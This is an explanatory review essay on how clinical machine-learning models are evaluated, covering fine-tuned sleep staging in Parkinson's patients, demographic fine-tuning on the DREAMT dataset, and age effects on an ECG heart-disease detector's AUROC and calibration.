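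The 0.82 is also a high baseline for measuring the drop. The pretrained model scored 0.76 on patients from a Boston sleep centre and 0.75 on adults with moderate to severe apnoea, the two public datasets most similar to the new populations. The team tested on only 3% of each dataset, so these scores come from a few dozen nights. Compared with those scores, the drop is about 0.10. Some of that may be due to differences in how the recordings were trimmed. The team cut the nights from the research centres and the Danish clinic to the time between lights off and lights on, but describes no such cut for the public recordings. Long stretches of wakefulness at either end of a recording are easy to label and tend to raise κ. The model's F1 for wake was 0.93 on the public recordings and 0.74 at the research centres.

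κ does hide one difference between the groups. After fine-tuning, the F1 for N1 was 0.59 in controls, 0.46 in Parkinson's patients without REM sleep behaviour disorder and 0.44 in those with it. But N1 took up about 18% of the controls' recordings and about 9% of the Parkinson's patients'. A detector that finds 55% of N1 epochs and wrongly flags 8% of the others would have an F1 of about 0.57 in the controls and 0.47 in the patients, with no difference in skill. Much of the N1 gap may be of this kind. Deep sleep is harder to explain in this way, since all the groups had similar amounts of it. Its F1 was 0.81 in controls and 0.75 in Parkinson's patients with the disorder.

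### Half the gain at a new clinic

At the Danish clinic, fine-tuning raised the mean κ by 0.04, half of the gain at the research centres. The other half probably came from learning how Aarhus, Cologne and Bonn record and score sleep, which doesn't help elsewhere. The research centres' tests used new people, but the network had already learned from data with the same equipment and scorers.

The median scores weaken this explanation. They rose by 0.06 in Aarhus, 0.07 in Cologne–Bonn and 0.05 at the Danish clinic, so a typical night at the clinic improved nearly as much as one at the research centres. The clinic's mean is well below its median because some nights scored very badly, and fine-tuning seems to have done little for those. Scores varied twice as much between nights at the clinic as at the research centres, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.09.

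The last column of the first table shows the effect of training on the Danish clinic's own nights, which should have recovered the missing gain if unfamiliar equipment and scoring habits had held the model back. This training raised the mean from 0.64 to 0.66, and the improvement in the median was not statistically significant. Retraining of any kind therefore added at most 0.06 at this clinic, 0.04 of which came from training on patients elsewhere. The remaining difficulty lies in the recordings or their labels.

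Two features of the test favour the model slightly. For the Danish nights, all ten fine-tuned networks voted on each epoch, while the pretrained score appears to come from a single network. Voting usually improves scores, so some of the 0.04 gain may come from voting rather than from the new patients. The hold-out clinic is also in the same country as one of the research centres, and a clinic on another continent would be a harder test. Strøm and colleagues acknowledge that almost all their participants were white northern Europeans.

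### Did the gap at the Danish clinic narrow?

The fine-tuned model's median κ was 0.75 in the Danish controls. It was 0.10 lower in patients with isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder, 0.11 lower in Parkinson's patients with the disorder and 0.16 lower in Parkinson's patients without it. The research centres had almost no gap.

The supplement to the earlier version gives each group's score before fine-tuning only for the research centres, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning narrowed or widened the Danish gap. The published 0.04 rise in the overall mean, across 87 controls and 117 patients, sets rough limits on the change. If the controls gained nothing, the patients must have gained 0.07 on average, and the gap shrank from about 0.19 to 0.12. If the patients gained nothing, the controls must have gained 0.09, and the gap grew from about 0.03 to 0.12. These figures are approximate because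 they mix means with medians.

Something in between is more likely, because every group at the research centres gained between 0.06 and 0.09. If the Danish groups also improved together, sleep staging got better for the patients but the gap stayed about the same. Training on the Danish clinic's own recordings didn't significantly improve any group's score, so there is no sign that more data of the same kind would close the gap.

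### Whom the patients were compared with

The fine-tuned model had no gap at the research centres and a large one at the Danish clinic, partly because different kinds of people served as controls.

| | Aarhus | Cologne–Bonn | Danish clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, number | 15 | 74 | 87 |
| Controls, median age | 70 | 62 | 52 |
| Isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder, median age | 66.5 | 67 | 65 |
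| Parkinson's, median age | 65 | 69 | 67 |
| Controls, mean AHI | 20.8 | 13.5 | 6.9 |
| Isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder, mean AHI | 10.4 | 7.9 | 13.4 |
| Parkinson's, mean AHI | 14.7 | 7.5 | 10.9 |

Most of the research controls had volunteered for screening because they, or someone else, had noticed movements at night, so they were not a sample of healthy people. *RBDtector*, which uses recordings from Cologne, describes how researchers there advertised in newspapers, interviewed those who replied by telephone and invited the ones who probably had REM sleep behaviour disorder for an overnight recording. Those whose recording ruled out the disorder became the controls. Many of them had sleep apnoea instead, which can cause movements that resemble acted-out dreams. In both centres the controls had more breathing interruptions than the patients, although the Cologne–Bonn controls were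 also a few years younger.

The Danish controls were other patients at the sleep clinic, 13 to 15 years younger than those with Parkinson's or REM sleep behaviour disorder. They also spent less time awake after falling asleep, 51 minutes compared with 98 for the Parkinson's patients.

Both choices of control group are reasonable. The research controls are the right comparison for screening, because a screening programme must distinguish patients from people who come because of restless nights. But these controls have problems of their own, which can hide an effect of the disease. The Danish controls can exaggerate it, because they also differ from the patients in age and apnoea. Results from the research centres alone would suggest that the model works equally well in Parkinson's disease, while results from the Danish clinic alone would suggest a gap.

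### How much age and apnoea explain

Strøm and colleagues fitted regressions to the fine-tuned model's κ on the research nights. One of them included age, sex, body mass index, AHI and diagnosis. It also let the average differ between the centres. Leaving out body mass index, whose coefficient rounds to zero, it is

κ = 0.912 − 0.002 × age − 0.002 × AHI − 0.013 × male + 0.005 × Parkinson's − 0.015 × REM sleep behaviour disorder

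where the last three variables are 1 for people in that category and 0 for everybody else. For a man of 67 with Parkinson's, the disorder and an AHI of 15, the expected κ is about 0.73.

Age and AHI were the only significant predictors of κ, which fell by about 0.02 for every ten additional years of age and for every ten additional breathing interruptions per hour. The mean κ was 0.75 for nights with an AHI below 15 and 0.71 for nights above it.

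The diagnosis coefficients help show whether the research controls concealed an effect of the disease. The Parkinson's coefficient has a standard error of about 0.01, so the data are hard to reconcile with a loss of more than about 0.02 from the disease itself at equal age and AHI. For REM sleep behaviour disorder, the plausible limit is about 0.03. The regression can't adjust for everything unusual about the controls, such as their restless nights, but age and apnoea did not mask a large Parkinson's effect at these centres.

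The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much of the Danish gap age and apnoea explain. The Parkinson's patients there were 15 years older than the controls and had 4 more interruptions per hour, which predicts a κ about 0.04 lower. The predicted drop for isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder is also about 0.04. That is between a quarter and two-fifths of the gaps, which were 0.10 to 0.16. The coefficients are rounded and come from an older group than the Danish controls, so the true share could be larger or smaller, but age and apnoea probably don't account for most of the gap.

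More advanced disease might explain the rest. The Aarhus patients had been diagnosed 1.5 years earlier on average, and findings by Diederich and colleagues suggest that sleep outside REM has changed little by then. The Danish clinic's patients included some with advanced Parkinson's, whose brain waves are more abnormal. The research data don't support this, because κ did not fall with disease duration, but they include few advanced cases. The Danish data contain little information about severity, so they can't be used to test the explanation.

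### Why the effect of age fades

Strøm and colleagues wanted to predict which nights the model would stage badly before any human had scored them. They used the model's confidence, because AHI depends on human scoring. For every epoch, U-Sleep gives each sleep stage a score, and the scores sum to 1. The confidence is the highest score. For example, confidence is high in an epoch with 0.9 for REM and low in one with 0.4 for N1 and 0.35 for wake.

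In a regression predicting κ from age, sex, body mass index, diagnosis, measures from the automatic staging and the night's average confidence, only confidence was significant. Each additional percentage point of confidence was associated with a κ 0.011 higher. The age coefficient was −0.003 in a regression on personal details alone, but it shrank to −0.001 in this one and was no longer significant (p = 0.07).

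Age probably still affects κ through the signal. If older brains produce less distinct waves, the model will be less certain and will also agree less with a human scorer. Once the regression includes the model's certainty, age explains little more. Older people still get lower scores, but the regression shows that a clinic can see much of the problem in the model's own output, without knowing the patient's age.

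Confidence is a useful but imprecise warning signal for single nights. The regression's predictions of κ were off by 0.052 on average, while guessing the overall average for every night would be off by about 0.07, given the spread in the scores. Confidence can also help identify doubtful human labels. On two nights the model was fairly confident (0.70 and 0.76) but agreed poorly with the original scorer (κ of 0.26 and 0.32). When another expert scored those nights, agreement with the model rose by more than 0.2 on both.

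A model's low confidence on a group of patients may also reflect the disease. *Sleep stage mixing is associated with poor prognosis* applied automatic staging to people with early Parkinson's and found more uncertain epochs than usual, including some that mixed features of wakefulness and deep sleep. Patients with more of this mixing had worse movement and thinking scores, and their movement declined faster. Assigning each epoch a single stage discards this information, whether a person or a model does the scoring.

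### Thirty-one nights scored again

To find out whether poor agreement on some nights came from errors by the model or errors in the labels, a second expert rescored 31 of the research recordings without seeing the original labels or the model's. The team chose the 21 nights on which the model and the original scorer had a κ below 0.6, and 10 nights above it. The bottom row of the table, which is not from the paper, weights the two groups by their share of all 339 nights, 6% of which were below 0.6.

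| κ | Original scorer and model | Original and second scorer | Second scorer and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 nights below 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 10 nights above 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| All 31 nights | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Weighted to all 339 nights | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

On the nights when the model did poorly, the two experts agreed with each other no better than either agreed with the model, so those nights are hard for people to score too.

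The team's choice of nights affects the numbers. A low κ can come from a difficult night or from bad luck, such as the original scorer having an off day. Picking the nights with the lowest κ selects for both, and a new scorer won't repeat the bad luck, so agreement with the model rises from 0.52 to 0.55. Strøm and colleagues point out this regression to the mean, which makes the first column a poor benchmark. The other two columns are a fair comparison because the team selected nights by the disagreement between the original scorer and the model, which treats the two alike. The model agreed with the new scorer as well as the original scorer did on both kinds of night.

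Strøm and colleagues also use regression to the mean to explain the good nights, where agreement with the model fell from 0.75 with the original scorer to 0.65 with the second. But they had drawn those ten nights evenly from the range between 0.6 and 0.9. Their average of 0.75 was almost exactly the average of all the nights, so regression to the mean would not lower it on a second reading. A likelier cause is that the model had learned the scoring habits of the research centres, since the original scorer had labelled part of its training data. Most of the fall was in deep sleep (N3), which the two experts scored differently and the model scored more like the original scorer. On the good nights, the F1 for N3 was 0.81 between the model and the original scorer, 0.54 between the model and the second scorer, and 0.52 between the two experts.

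The team concludes that the model "does not appear overfitted", meaning that it is not fitted too closely to its training labels. The fall on the good nights suggests some overfitting. Ten nights is a small sample, but the difference was statistically significant in the team's own test.

### Testing the claim of human-level agreement

Strøm and colleagues write that the model achieves human-level agreement. Their benchmark for Parkinson's disease, a κ of about 0.61, comes from Danker-Hopfe, Kunz and colleagues (2004), *Interrater reliability between scorers from eight European sleep laboratories*. In that study, experts from two different laboratories scored each recording from 98 patients with various disorders. Agreement was 0.68 across all patients and reached 0.82 in those with generalised anxiety disorder.

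The benchmark is limited by its small Parkinson's group, since its 98 patients were spread over several disorders, and by scoring that predates the 2007 manual. Strøm and colleagues also cite the study as finding that older age predicts poorer agreement, but according to its abstract, age significantly affected agreement only on two individual stages, N2 and deep sleep.

At the research centres, the fine-tuned model scored 0.72 to 0.75 in people with Parkinson's, well above the benchmark of 0.61. This does not show that it stages sleep better than experts do, because Danker-Hopfe's experts came from different laboratories, while the model had trained on labels from the same centres that supplied the test nights. The paper warns that a model clearly above human agreement "would raise concerns about overfitting". The weighted figures from the rescored nights are a better guide. κ was about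 0.63 between the two experts, close to the benchmark, and about 0.64 between the model and the expert whose labels it had not learned from. On that evidence the model is as good as another human scorer. The estimate is rough, because ten nights represent more than 300, and the team cautions against using the rescored sample to estimate human agreement over the whole dataset.

The Danish clinic's results lead to the same conclusion. The model's median κ was 0.59 or 0.64 for Parkinson's patients, close to the human benchmark of 0.61, and 0.75 for controls, close to the 0.76 that human scorers reach in the meta-analysis by Lee and colleagues. The model's gap between the two groups, 0.11 to 0.16, is about the same as the human gap of 0.15. If both benchmarks hold for this clinic, the model has no room to improve there, and better training can't narrow the gap. But nobody rescored any of the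 Danish nights, so the level of human agreement there is unknown.

Human-level agreement is therefore a defensible description of the model, but it does not mean the results are equally reliable for every patient. Sleep stage labels are still less reliable for Parkinson's patients than for younger patients, whether the model or a person does the scoring.

### Keeping only the REM sleep the model is sure of

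Mistakes in N1 or N3 matter little for diagnosing REM sleep behaviour disorder, but labelling wakefulness as REM is a serious error because a waking person's active muscles would look like evidence of the disorder. Strøm and colleagues therefore tried accepting a REM label only if the model's confidence was above a threshold.

Precision, the share of epochs the model labeled REM that the human scorer also labeled REM, was 85.3% for the fine-tuned model without a threshold and 95.6% with a threshold of 0.8. Most of the improvement over the pretrained model came from the threshold rather than the fine-tuning, since the pretrained model's precision was 82.2% and the same threshold raised it by 9.4 points. Fine-tuning also increased the number of people whose muscle activity could be measured, which requires at least five minutes of REM sleep. With the fine-tuned model, 323 people kept that much,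 compared with 302 with the pretrained one.

The drawback is that the threshold discards some REM sleep. Recall, the share of true REM epochs that the model keeps, is 0.68 at a threshold of 0.8 in the earlier version of the paper and 0.89 in the published one. The published version treats epochs below the threshold as unclassified and leaves them out of its comparison tables, which probably explains the higher figure. The relevant figure for how much REM sleep is lost is 0.68.

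On an average research night with 62 minutes of REM sleep, the model without a threshold labels about 66 minutes as REM, 10 of them wrongly. With the threshold, it labels about 44 minutes, 2 of them wrongly. The threshold is therefore useful for measuring muscle activity, which needs a clean sample of REM sleep rather than the whole night, but it would be a bad choice for measuring total REM sleep or REM latency.

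Cooray's random forest had benefited from the same trade without aiming for it. It missed more than half of the patients' REM sleep but seldom labelled anything else as REM. A second classifier, which used its stages to detect the disorder, was right for 92% of people, compared with 96% when it used human staging. (The patients and the healthy people came from different collections, which may have made both figures too high.)

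Selecting confident epochs could also distort the diagnosis. Strøm and colleagues found that the model is less confident in epochs with arousals (brief partial awakenings), and they note that algorithms may mistake REM sleep with a lot of movement for wakefulness. If the model is least sure of the epochs in which a patient kicks or shouts, the threshold will remove some of the best evidence for the disorder and make the patient's REM sleep look more normal than it is. They had no video to check this, and they have not yet compared the epochs the threshold keeps with those an expert would choose.

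## Separate models for separate patient groups in a 100-patient dataset

In the Parkinson's study, fine-tuning raised the controls' scores as much as the patients', so most of what the network learned had little to do with the disease. A model tuned to one kind of patient may still beat a general model on those patients. Hossain and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Demographic-Aware Transfer Learning for Sleep Stage Classification in Clinical Polysomnography*, tested this within a single clinic, where a change of equipment can't confuse the result. They used DREAMT, a set of overnight recordings from 100 patients of Duke University's sleep laboratory. PhysioNet, which hosts the dataset, describes it as a resource for testing smartwatch sleep staging on people with varied sleep patterns. The patients were 21 to 87 years old, and 74 had an AHI of 5 or more.

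The team trained a network on 80 patients and tested it on the other 20, rotating the groups until every patient had been tested once. This gave a baseline κ of 0.589. They then fine-tuned copies of the network at a tenth of the initial learning rate, each on one group defined by sex, age, apnoea severity or a combination of two of these. They report that 35 of 37 tuned models beat the baseline and conclude that a single model for all patients is suboptimal.

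### Thirty-five models, four below the baseline

The paper's tables list 35 tuned models, not 37. The last column below, which is not from the paper, averages the tuned κ values, weighted by the number of patients in each group.

| Groups defined by | Models | Patients in each | Tuned κ | Models below 0.589 | Average κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 45–55 | 0.629–0.680 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Age | 3 | 33–34 | 0.631–0.652 | 0 | 0.64 |
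| Apnoea severity | 4 | 24–26 | 0.607–0.686 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Sex and severity | 8 | 8–16 | 0.521–0.718 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Sex and age | 6 | 13–21 | 0.580–0.677 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Age and severity | 12 | 5–14 | 0.516–0.770 | 2 | 0.62 |

So 31 of 35 models beat the baseline. Hossain and Kshirsagar discuss the other four in their text, which makes the headline count hard to explain. Their abstract also gives 12.9% as the largest improvement, while the text reports one of 18.1%.

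These percentages are differences in κ multiplied by 100. The model tuned on men reached a κ of 0.680, compared with 0.589 for the baseline, and the paper calls this 0.091 difference a 9.1% improvement. Relative to the baseline, the improvement is 15%.

### A baseline scored on everyone

The larger problem is that the two scores in each comparison come from different sets of patients. The men's model has a κ of 0.680 on men, but the baseline's κ of 0.589 is for men and women together. If the baseline scored 0.68 on the men and 0.51 on the women, it would also average about 0.589, and tuning would not have improved the score for men.

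Groups in this dataset probably do differ in difficulty. In *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram*, Sandhu, Koenig and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network from scratch on each of the four severity groups in DREAMT. Accuracy was 76.1% in patients without apnoea and 67.5% in those with severe apnoea. The bottom row below is a rough estimate of how such differences would change the gains from tuning, assuming that the baseline's 70.5% accuracy varied between groups as much as these networks' accuracy did.

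| Accuracy | No apnoea | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the group (Sandhu and colleagues) | 76.1% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the group (Hossain and Kshirsagar) | 77.8% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 71.7% |
| Gain over the baseline for everyone (points) | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Estimated gain over the group's own baseline (points) | 2.9 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 5.4 |

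The estimate is only an illustration, because the networks differ and Sandhu and colleagues used one brain-wave channel, while Hossain and Kshirsagar used seven channels of several kinds. But it shows how much the comparison between groups depends on the missing scores. Patients with severe apnoea go from the smallest gain to the second largest, and patients without apnoea go from the largest to the smallest. Hossain and Kshirsagar attribute the modest gain in severe apnoea to disrupted sleep, but disrupted sleep may instead have lowered the baseline's score in those patients by more than it lowered the tuned model's.

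The four models that scored below 0.589 are equally hard to interpret. Three were for patients with severe apnoea. The model for women with severe apnoea scored only 0.521, but the baseline may have done even worse on those 12 women.

The paper gives no baseline scores by patient group. Calculating them would need no further training, because every patient was in a test set once and the baseline has already labelled all 100 nights. Those nights would only need to be sorted by patient group.

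### The right comparator

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) sets out two conditions that a model adapted to groups should meet. Each group's version should perform at least as well for that group as a generic model, and at least as well as any other group's version. Both conditions compare models on the same patients.

One of their examples is a model that screens 1,152 people for sleep apnoea. Adding age and sex to its inputs lowered the error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% in women over 60. Training a separate model for each of six groups lowered the error on new patients by 7 points overall, but raised it by 7.8 points in the worst-affected group.

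For the 33 DREAMT patients over 65, the test would compare the κ of the model tuned on their age group with that of the baseline and of the models tuned on younger patients. In the Seoul study of age-specific staging, comparing models across age groups showed that older patients did no better with the model trained on their own age group.

### What extra training could explain

After tuning, the average κ across the three age groups was 0.64, 0.05 above the baseline. Both scores cover the same 100 patients, although an average of group κ values isn't quite the same as a κ over everyone. Accuracy also rose, from 70.5% to an average of 74.5%.

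Matching the model to the patients is only one possible reason for any gain from tuning. In the five-fold tests, the patients used for tuning had already been in the pretraining data, so tuning meant further training on some of the same patients at a lower learning rate. If pretraining had stopped before the network had learned all it could from its 80 patients, further training on almost any of them might have helped.

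The averages in the first table fit this explanation. The average tuned κ was between 0.62 and 0.65 no matter how the team divided the patients. If a close match were the cause, groups defined by both sex and severity should have done better than groups defined by either alone, but they did slightly worse. This isn't conclusive, because smaller groups also leave less data for tuning, which could cancel any benefit of a closer match.

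The study lacks a control that fine-tunes on random groups. To test the over-65 model, the team could draw a random group of the same size from all ages, fine-tune a copy of the network on it with the same settings, and score that copy on the over-65s it had not trained on. Many such draws would give a range of scores. If the age-tuned model's 0.652 fell inside that range, choosing patients by age would have added nothing detectable. A simpler control, needing less compute, would continue training on all 80 patients at the lower rate, which might make the 35 separate models unnecessary.

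There are reasons to expect matching to have a small effect. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) describes as a prevailing assumption that more training data from a subgroup improves performance on it, and treats this as something to check for each model and subgroup. Fiorillo and colleagues had found that seven age-specific models did no better than a shared one on the much larger Bern registry.

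Another doubt is that the scores for the small groups may be too high, because some test patients may have been in the pretraining data. Hossain and Kshirsagar write that they tested each tuned model only on patients its pretrained version had never seen. This is easy with five rounds of tuning, because the rounds can follow the five pretraining splits, but they used three rounds for the combined groups. Each third of a group would then have to fall within a single pretraining test set of 20 people, which is unlikely for groups scattered across all five sets. The paper doesn't explain how they managed this.

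### Deep sleep in the over-65s

The model tuned on patients over 65 had the highest κ of the three age models, 0.652, but its F1 for deep sleep (N3) was only 0.209. It improved on the baseline in κ but not in macro-F1, where it scored 0.619 against the baseline's 0.647. Of all 35 models, seven fall below the baseline on macro-F1, compared with four on κ.

κ hardly registers the failure because N3 makes up only 3.4% of the epochs in this dataset, about 13 minutes per patient. The model for men over 65 had an F1 of 0.018 for N3, which means it found almost none of their deep sleep, and still reached a κ of 0.673.

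Hossain and Kshirsagar attribute the low N3 scores to the loss of deep sleep with age, which is plausible for the group as a whole. But when they divided the same 33 people by apnoea severity, the four resulting models had N3 F1 scores of 0.700, 0.589, 0.028 and 0.490, from no apnoea to severe. Neither age nor apnoea would produce that sequence. With so little deep sleep to score, one or two patients may supply most of a group's N3 epochs, and the F1 then depends on how the model does on them.

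### Groups of 5 to 16 patients

κ is fragile in the same way. If it varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.1, as it did in the research recordings of the Parkinson's study, the average over n patients has a standard error of 0.1/√n, which is 0.045 for 5 patients and 0.025 for 16. The κ of 0.516 for the five under-50s with severe apnoea could easily be 0.09 too high or too low. In each of the three rounds of testing, the team tuned that group's models on only three or four people.

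A standard deviation of 0.1 between patients may be too low for some groups. Tallal, Agrawal and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Modulation-Based Feature Extraction for Robust Sleep Stage Classification Across Apnea-Based Cohorts*, tested a different network on the 26 DREAMT patients without apnoea, in five batches of about five. κ averaged 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.11 between batches, more than twice the 0.045 expected if the standard deviation between patients were 0.1. Some of that spread comes from retraining the network for every batch. The baseline of Hossain and Kshirsagar, however, varied by only 0.015 between test sets of 20, which suggests a standard deviation between patients below 0.1.

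Scoring both models on the same patients would also reduce the noise. A patient whose recording is hard to stage lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less than either score does.

*MOTOR* (2023), which introduces a model that predicts medical events from patient records, shows how to report such a comparison. For each subgroup, it gives the C statistics of the new model and an older one, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference. The C statistic is a measure similar to AUROC for events that occur at different times. In women, the new model scored 0.058 higher (interval 0.049 to 0.067). In the very small group of American Indian and Alaska Native patients, it scored 0.022 lower (interval −0.209 to 0.171), but that interval is so wide that the result gives almost no information about which model is better for them. Hossain and Kshirsagar give no intervals for any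 of their groups.

### Thirty-five chances to be lucky

Testing many groups makes it likely that some will stand out by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 35 comparisons in which nothing had changed would produce 1.75 false findings on average. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false finding would be 83%. But each patient here appears in six of the groups, so a few unusual patients can raise or lower several results together.

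The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 35 tests, a threshold of 5% becomes 0.14%. The table shows how far a group's κ must be from a fixed baseline to pass, assuming a standard deviation of 0.1 between patients.

| Patients in the group | Standard error | Difference needed, one test | Difference needed, 35 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
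| 5 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 33 | 0.017 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

By this standard, none of the four results below the baseline is distinguishable from chance. Neither is the gain of 0.083 in the six over-65s with severe apnoea, which the paper presents as a benefit of combining age and severity. Suriyakumar and colleagues apply the same logic to their two conditions. With twelve groups, this means 12 comparisons with the generic model and 132 with other groups' models.

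Picking out the best group also exaggerates its score. If all twelve groups defined by age and severity had a true κ of 0.62 and about eight patients each, we would still expect the best to score about 0.68 and the worst about 0.57.

The observed range, from 0.516 to 0.770, is wider than that, so some of the differences are probably real. The eight patients under 50 without apnoea scored 0.770, and their gain of 0.181 exceeds even the corrected threshold. But that test only shows that they scored higher than the whole cohort did under the baseline. The Bern regression predicts that young patients without apnoea are among the easiest to stage, so these eight may have scored well before any tuning.

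### What the study supports

In a network trained on only 80 patients, further training on subsets of them raised κ by about 0.05 on average, and the choice of subset made little difference. The groups for sex, age and severity all showed the gain, but they divide the same 100 people in different ways, so they don't confirm one another independently. The study doesn't establish that tailoring a model to a patient's sex, age or apnoea caused the gain. Sandhu and colleagues, who work with Kshirsagar, already cite it as showing that demographic fine-tuning improves staging.

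Hossain and Kshirsagar suggest that a clinic could keep several tuned models and choose one by patient characteristics, and they consider sex and apnoea severity the most reliable basis. Sex is known before the recording starts, but the AHI, which measures apnoea severity, depends on total sleep time. A clinic using it would have to score the patient's sleep stages before choosing a model to score them, or rely on an earlier recording.

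## A heart-disease detector that scores lower in older patients

Unlike sleep staging models, most clinical models produce a single risk per patient, and testers usually judge them by AUROC and calibration. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) used both measures to test a model that looks for heart disease in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a brief recording of the heart's electrical activity. The model's AUROC fell steadily with patient age, which they think probably reflects the mix of patients.

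### The model, the label and the patients

Structural heart disease covers faults in the heart's valves, walls and pumping. Doctors diagnose it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that is harder to get than an ECG. EchoNext-Mini uses a ten-second ECG, five measurements from it, and the patient's age and sex to estimate the risk that an echocardiogram would find disease. Its developers released it with a dataset of 100,000 ECGs from 36,286 patients at a New York hospital. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved a larger model from the same group, EchoNext, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM.

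Otabor and colleagues tested the released model without retraining it, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients from a Boston hospital. They selected adults who had an ECG and then an echocardiogram within a year, and kept the latest suitable ECG for each patient. This gave 45,878 patients with a median age of 68. Half of them had the echocardiogram within two days of the ECG.

A patient counts as having structural heart disease if the scan shows at least one of eleven conditions. These include a left ventricle that pumps out 45% or less of its blood per beat, a heart wall at least 1.3 cm thick, and a valve with a moderate or severe leak. The Boston database lacks some of the fields used in New York, so the team substituted the nearest equivalents. Like the developers, they treated a blank field as no disease.

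By this definition, 47% of the patients had structural heart disease. The figure is high because a doctor had ordered a scan for each patient, so the results don't apply to screening the general public. The model's AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on the New York test patients.

### Scores in three age bands

| Age | Patients | Share with disease | AUROC (95% interval) | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
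| Under 65 | 19,492 | 31.7% | 0.773 (0.766–0.779) | 0.91 |
| 65 to 79 | 15,360 | 50.9% | 0.751 (0.743–0.758) | 0.84 |
| 80 and over | 11,026 | 69.5% | 0.732 (0.722–0.742) | 0.79 |

The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the 0.041 AUROC gap between the youngest and oldest bands. The rise in disease prevalence from 32% to 70% can't explain the gap by itself, because AUROC, unlike κ, doesn't depend on how common the condition is.

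The calibration slope measures how fast the real rate of disease rises with the predicted risk, both in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A slope of 1 means they rise at the same rate, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, if the slope is 0.79 and the model's 50% predictions are accurate, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a real risk of 85%, and a predicted 10% to a real 15%.

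Otabor and colleagues consider case mix the more likely cause of the falling AUROC. They add that the original EchoNext developers reported a similar decline with age, which suggests the decline comes from the task rather than from the Boston data.

### How AUROC can fall when every risk is right

Suppose there are two groups of 200 patients, and half of each group has the disease. In the first group, half of the patients have a 10% risk of disease and half have a 90% risk. In the second, the risks are 40% and 60%. The model predicts each patient's risk exactly, so it is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

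| | Risks 0.1 and 0.9 | Risks 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients at the lower and higher risk | 10 and 90 | 40 and 60 |
| Healthy patients at the lower and higher risk | 90 and 10 | 60 and 40 |
| Pairs of one sick and one healthy patient | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sick patient has the higher risk | 8,100 | 3,600 |
| Both have the same risk (counts as half) | 1,800 | 4,800 |
| Sick patient has the lower risk | 100 | 1,600 |
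| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The model is equally good in both groups, but patients in the second group are more alike, so even correct risk estimates often fail to separate the sick from the healthy. Switching to another model that uses the same information would not help.

Older heart patients may be more like the second group. Many 85-year-olds without structural heart disease probably have valves or walls just short of the threshold, and several other illnesses that also change the ECG. The AUROC also depends on which diseases patients have. It was 0.837 for a weak right ventricle but 0.679 for a thickened wall, and the model detected severe thickening better than mild. If thickened walls account for more of the disease in older patients, the AUROC for the combined label will be lower in that group. The paper doesn't break the eleven conditions down by age, so this explanation is a guess.

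Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the point in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They analysed several ways groups can differ, and in none of them is the best possible model guaranteed to score equally in all groups.

### Hypertension in Chile

Measuring AUROC within age bands also lowers it when age is a strong predictor. Yáñez-Sepúlveda, Becerra-Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination …*, trained models to recognise people with high blood pressure in a Chilean national survey. They counted anyone on blood pressure medication as having high blood pressure, and left blood pressure readings out of the inputs. Their main model had an AUROC of 0.890 on 1,412 people it had not trained on, but a much lower one in every age band.

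| Age | People tested | With hypertension | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 44 | 594 | 40 | 0.760 (0.685–0.829) |
| 45 to 64 | 480 | 218 | 0.742 (0.691–0.782) |
| 65 and over | 338 | 266 | 0.746 (0.685–0.807) |
| Everyone | 1,412 | 524 | 0.890 (0.872–0.906) |

The score drops by 0.14 after stratifying by age because this removes the pairs that are easy to rank. There are about 465,000 ways to pair a person who has hypertension with one who doesn't, and both people are in the same age band in only 21% of these pairs. The model ranks about 75% of the same-band pairs correctly, so it must rank about 93% of the rest correctly to reach 0.89 overall. The rest are easy because the person with hypertension is usually older than the person without it.

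Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues conclude that the lower scores are an expected result of the split and don't mean that the model is merely a stand-in for age. They note that a model without age still scored 0.864. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because that model still used estimated kidney function, which is calculated with a formula that includes age and was the second most influential input in the full model. A model with only age, sex and waist-to-height ratio scored 0.882.

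The same effect explains why EchoNext-Mini's overall AUROC of 0.790 is higher than its score in any age band. About a third of the Boston pairs fall within a band, and the model ranks 76% of them correctly, compared with about 80% of the pairs that cross bands. The over-80s score 0.058 below the overall AUROC, but the under-65s also score 0.017 below it. Comparing one band with another avoids this problem, and the Chilean model showed no clear gap between bands. Its intervals are wide, so a gap the size of the Boston one could easily have gone unnoticed.

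### Recalibration, step by step

EchoNext-Mini also predicts a separate risk for each of the eleven conditions, and all of these risks were far too high. The average predicted risk of a pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) was 39%, but 0.6% of the patients had one. The risks were also far too high for the New York test patients, so the fault is in the released model. Its outputs largely fail to reflect how rare each condition is.

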